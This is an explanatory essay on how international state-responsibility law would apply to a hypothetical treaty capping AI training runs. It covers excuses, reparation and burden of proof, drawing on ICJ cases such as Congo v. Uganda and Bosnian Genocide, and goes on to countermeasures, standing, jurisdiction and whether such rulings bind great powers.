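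If rebels seized the region where the data centre stood, B could probably rely on force majeure. F's forged records give B a weaker claim, because B could still have inspected the machines. If B owed only reasonable effort, it may not need an excuse for missing the forgery. Force majeure matters more for duties of result, such as registering every large data centre. But a court might decide that by accepting such a duty, B also accepted the risk that someone would hide a data centre.

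**Necessity** excuses a breach only if the state had no other way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril, and the breach did not seriously impair an essential interest of the states owed the duty. The treaty may rule out this excuse, and a state that contributed to the danger cannot use it. Hungary claimed necessity in *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* (1997), after abandoning a Danube dam project it had agreed to build with Czechoslovakia. The ICJ accepted that Hungary's environment was an essential interest, but found that the dangers were too uncertain and too distant and that Hungary had other ways to deal with them.

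In an AI dispute, B might claim that it let F exceed the cap because a rival was about to deploy a dangerous model. B would have to prove that the danger was imminent and that only a larger model of its own could avert it. D would reply that the larger model endangered everyone else. Fear of losing a commercial race would not be enough. Negotiators who worry about emergencies could write a procedure for them into the treaty, such as a temporary exemption by vote of the treaty body, and rule out the necessity defence in all other cases.

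### Stopping the breach

If D proves a breach that is still going on, B must first stop it. A missing licensing law is a breach that continues until B passes one. If F's run is still under way, B must halt it. Payment does not release B from the treaty, so B cannot legally buy an exemption for F, even where an economist would call the breach efficient.

Once the run is over, D will want B to deal with the model. Whether B must do so depends on the treaty's wording. If the treaty prohibits only training, the breach may have ended with the run, and the surviving model is its consequence. D could then ask for restitution, which means restoring the earlier situation and is owed unless that is impossible or wholly disproportionate. Deleting F's copies would come close to restoring it, but would not remove copies that criminals already held. If the treaty also required parties to prevent the possession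 of such models, B's breach would continue as long as it let F keep one, and D would not have to argue about restitution.

D may also ask for guarantees that the breach won't happen again. In *LaGrand* (2001), Germany complained that Arizona had executed two German brothers after officials waited many years from their arrest to tell them of their consular rights. The United States described a programme to train officials and send them instructions, and the ICJ held that its commitment to the programme satisfied Germany's request for a general assurance. *Avena*, three years later, concerned the same kind of failure, though many of the arrests in that case came before the programme. A useful guarantee from B would be one that outsiders can check, such as a funded inspectorate with a published number of visits.

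### Two judgments on compensation

A responsible state must make full reparation for the injury its wrongful act caused. It is often hard to prove that a failure to supervise caused an injury, because someone else did the harm directly. Two ICJ judgments treat this problem differently.

In *Bosnian Genocide* (2007), the Court found that Serbia had failed to try to prevent the Srebrenica massacre. But the Court could not be sufficiently certain that Serbia would have averted the massacre by doing its duty, so it awarded no compensation for the killings and treated its declaration of the breach as the appropriate remedy. According to the Nuhanovic Foundation's *Reparations Database*, Bosnia had not explicitly asked for compensation for this failure.

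In *Congo v. Uganda* (2005), the ICJ held Uganda responsible for killings and looting by its soldiers during their unlawful operations in the eastern Congo from August 1998 to June 2003. In the district of Ituri, which Uganda occupied, the court also held it responsible for not restraining others, including rebel groups acting on their own account and private persons who plundered minerals. Senior Ugandan officers had helped companies trade in these minerals.

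In the 2022 ruling, the Court reversed the burden of proof for Ituri. Uganda owed reparation for a particular injury there unless it could show that its failure as an occupying power had not caused the injury. Uganda cited *Bosnian Genocide* (2007) and argued that third parties would have done the damage anyway. The Court replied that the earlier judgment dealt only with the Genocide Convention, whereas this case concerned an occupation. Elsewhere in the Congo, the usual burden of proof applied. Uganda did not control the rebel groups outside Ituri and had not breached any duty of vigilance over them, so it owed nothing for their acts as such.

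This difference could decide D's claim. In the earlier numerical example, there is a 60 per cent chance that supervision would have prevented F's violation. Under the 2007 approach, that is probably not certain enough, and D would receive none of its 200 million dollars. Under the Ituri approach, B would have to prove that the violation would have happened anyway. With only a 40 per cent chance of that, B could not prove it and would owe the full amount. A treaty could instead award damages in proportion to the chance, which would give D 120 million.

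A court would probably start from the 2007 approach, because B is not occupying foreign land. D could reply that a government has at least as much power over a data centre at home as Uganda had over Ituri. That is a fair factual point, but *Corfu Channel* held that territorial control alone does not shift the burden of proof. The result would be predictable only if the treaty had a clause on who bears that burden.

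Even if B's neglect caused the run, B can also argue that the criminals would have attacked the hospitals with another model that complied with the cap. D would need technical evidence that the attack depended on abilities of F's model that lawful models lacked.

### How much a state recovers

By the end of the proceedings, the Congo was asking for more than 11 billion dollars. The Court awarded 325 million, or about 3 per cent of that: 225 million for harm to people, 40 million for property and 60 million for natural resources. These sums covered both the conduct of Uganda's soldiers and Uganda's lack of vigilance in Ituri, without separate figures for each.

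Much of the Congo's claim failed because it rested on statistics. For civilian deaths, the Congo began with an estimate of 3.9 million deaths above the normal rate, rounded it up to 4 million, divided by ten to be cautious, and multiplied by 0.45 for Uganda's share, which gave 180,000. The Court objected that such estimates do not show which deaths Uganda's wrongful acts caused. It also rejected a claim of 5.7 billion for damage to the whole economy, because the link had to be "sufficiently direct and certain" and an uninterrupted chain of events was not enough.

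An AI disaster could produce the same kinds of loss. D could probably prove what its hospitals spent on new computers and emergency care. It would have more trouble claiming for a fall in its stock market or for deaths that appear only as a rise in the national mortality rate.

But a claimant doesn't have to document every loss. The Court required less proof of the amount of damage than of responsibility, and did not insist on the name of every victim. Where the evidence clearly shows an injury but not its exact size, the Court may award a global sum within the range that the evidence suggests. It relied heavily on UN investigations from nearer the time, and gave little weight to forms that the Congo had collected years later. D should therefore record its losses as soon as the attack happens. The Lieber Institute's *The ICJ's Armed Activities Reparations Judgment* observes that the ruling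 opens several new questions about evidence, including how a state can predict an award when the Court does not publish a calculation.

B does not necessarily owe less because others also caused the harm. The Court rejected the 45 per cent figure that the Congo had based on the share of its territory under Ugandan influence. It also held that concurrent causes do not by themselves free a state from paying. Sometimes one state must repair the whole injury, as Albania had to, and sometimes the court divides responsibility among those who caused it. If F's home state also neglected its duties, B could not be sure in advance whether it would owe full reparation or only a share.

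The Court ordered Uganda to pay five annual instalments of 65 million dollars from September 2022, with 6 per cent interest on late payments, and was satisfied that Uganda could afford them. Uganda's foreign minister called the ruling unfair and wrong (Athumani 2022, *Uganda Rejects UN Court Ruling It Must Compensate DRC for Invasion*). In September 2022, Ugandan officials said they had paid the first instalment.

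### Who may complain

Under Article 42, D counts as an injured state if B owed the duty to D individually, or owed it to a group of states and the breach specially affected D. The attack on D's hospitals would meet the second condition. A state can also be injured without any damage if a breach radically changes the position of every other party. The Commission had disarmament treaties in mind, because each party gives up weapons only if the others do. A cap on AI training is similar, so every party might count as injured by a serious breach.

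Article 48 lets other states complain if the treaty protects a common interest of its parties. They can demand that B stop, guarantee that it won't repeat the breach, and pay D, but they cannot claim money for themselves. The ICJ accepted this kind of complaint in its 2012 judgment on Belgium's suit against Senegal, which had failed to submit the case of Hissène Habré to prosecutors. The court held that any party to the torture convention could ask Senegal to comply, even if the breach had not specially affected that party. An AI treaty would benefit from an explicit clause giving all its parties this right, because the states that notice a violation may not be the ones it harms.

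### Countermeasures and suspension

D can respond without going to court. Articles 49 to 54 of the ILC Articles allow an injured state to take countermeasures, such as suspending a trade concession D owes B. D must first call on B to comply, notify it of the planned measures and offer to negotiate, though D can take urgent steps to protect its rights. The measures must aim to make B comply, should be reversible as far as possible, and must end when B complies. D may not use force or violate basic human rights, and it must stop if B has ended the breach and the dispute is before a court that can bind them both.

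Countermeasures must also be proportionate. When Hungary abandoned the Danube project, Czechoslovakia diverted most of the river into a canal on its own territory. The ICJ held in 1997 that this was disproportionate because it deprived Hungary of its fair share of a common resource. D would face a similar objection if it answered B's breach by training its own model above the cap. It owes compliance with the cap to all the parties, including those that have not breached it, and nobody can reverse what it learns from the run.

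D also acts at its own risk, because its measures were unlawful if a court later finds that B had supervised F properly. The ILC Articles leave open whether uninjured states may also take countermeasures. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments froze about 300 billion dollars of Russian reserves, and lawyers still disagree about whether general international law allows uninjured states to do this. If the parties to an AI treaty want to act together, they should write that power into the treaty.

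Under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention, if a party commits a material breach, which includes violating a provision essential to the treaty's purpose, the other parties can agree unanimously to suspend or end the treaty. A specially affected party can suspend it between itself and the offender. Any other party can suspend it for itself if the breach radically changes everyone's position. These rules could be dangerous for an AI cap, because one serious breach might allow every party to leave the cap at once. Negotiators could reduce the risk by requiring the treaty body to find a material breach before anyone suspends the treaty.

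All these responses depend on a breach by a state. If F violated the cap but B supervised it properly, and F's conduct is not attributable to any state, D has no claim under the treaty for the harm it suffered.

| D's response | What D needs | Available if only F is at fault? |
|---|---|---|
| Ask B for an explanation | An unlawful incident on B's territory | Yes |
| Prosecute F or ban its products | Power under D's own law | Yes, within D's trade treaties |
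| Demand that B stop the breach and pay | A breach by B | No |
| Take countermeasures against B | A breach by B that injures D | No |
| Suspend the treaty | A material breach by a party | No |
| Sue B | Consent to the court's jurisdiction | D can sue but should lose |

Even without a breach by B, D can take unfriendly but lawful steps, such as refusing visas to F's directors or cancelling a research partnership. These may hurt F more than a lawsuit would hurt B. If B ignores D's request for an explanation, or leaves F free to repeat the run, B's own conduct may become a breach.

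### Getting before a court

The ICJ can decide a dispute between states only if both have consented. They can agree to submit a particular dispute, accept jurisdiction in a treaty, or make a general declaration accepting it in advance. Fewer than half of the UN's members have such a declaration in force, and Britain is the only permanent member of the Security Council that does.

The war in the Congo shows why a state's acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction matters. Uganda and Rwanda both sent troops into the country, and their armies fought each other in the city of Kisangani. The Congo sued both. Uganda had accepted the Court's jurisdiction in a 1963 declaration, and the Court eventually ordered it to pay 325 million dollars. Rwanda had made no such declaration, and in 2006 the Court dismissed the case without deciding whether Rwanda had broken the law.

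D may not be able to sue B just because both have joined the AI treaty. The treaty needs a clause accepting the jurisdiction of the ICJ or an arbitral tribunal, and it should not allow reservations to that clause. Rwanda made a reservation excluding the ICJ's jurisdiction when it joined the Genocide Convention, and the Court upheld it. Negotiators could also let a technical panel establish facts without further consent from the state concerned. Governments may accept a panel more readily than a court, and a finding that F's run exceeded the cap would save D much of the work of proving its case.

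### Whether any of this binds great powers

Sceptics argue that legal responsibility is effective against Uganda and Albania but not against the countries that matter most for AI. Their best example is the *Nicaragua* case. The United States stopped taking part in 1985, after the ICJ had ruled that it had jurisdiction, and then withdrew its general acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction. When the Court ruled against the United States in 1986, Nicaragua asked the Security Council to call for compliance, and the United States vetoed the resolution. Nicaragua dropped its claim for compensation in 1991 under a new government. China likewise refused to take part in the arbitration that the Philippines brought over the South China Sea, and rejected the award in 2016.

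Small states can also refuse to comply. Albania paid nothing on the *Corfu Channel* judgment for more than forty years, until it settled with Britain in 1992 for 2 million dollars. But Albania had no veto, and isolation harmed it more than it would normally harm a great power.

Great powers have nevertheless paid and changed policy. Britain was the world's leading naval power when it paid for the damage done by the *Alabama*, and the Soviet Union paid Canada over the debris from *Cosmos 954*. In December 2003 President Bush lifted tariffs on steel after the World Trade Organization ruled against them and the European Union prepared to retaliate against about 2.2 billion dollars of American exports. Even Russia, which had boycotted the proceedings over its seizure of the Greenpeace ship *Arctic Sunrise*, agreed in 2019 to pay 2.7 million euros.

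In most of these cases the loser could bear the burden of complying and wanted something from the other side, such as good relations or access to a market. None required a great power to give up a weapon or technology it considered vital. After the steel case, the United States blocked appointments to the WTO's appeal body, which has been unable to hear cases since December 2019. A legal finding that an American or Chinese laboratory had exceeded the cap would therefore probably not by itself make Washington or Beijing stop it.

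The finding would still make countermeasures safer for injured states, since they would no longer have to rely on their own judgment of the facts. It would also give governments that are reluctant to offend a great power a reason to act together, for instance by denying its laboratories access to data centres or chip-making equipment. The United States and China each depend on other countries for parts of the supply chain, so those countries can apply some pressure if they are willing to accept the consequences.

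The objection is also weaker for states that host data centres or chip factories but are not great powers. Many of them depend on imported chips and foreign investment and have more to lose from a dispute. If F wanted to escape supervision at home, it would probably go to one of these states, where D's complaint would have the best chance of producing a result.
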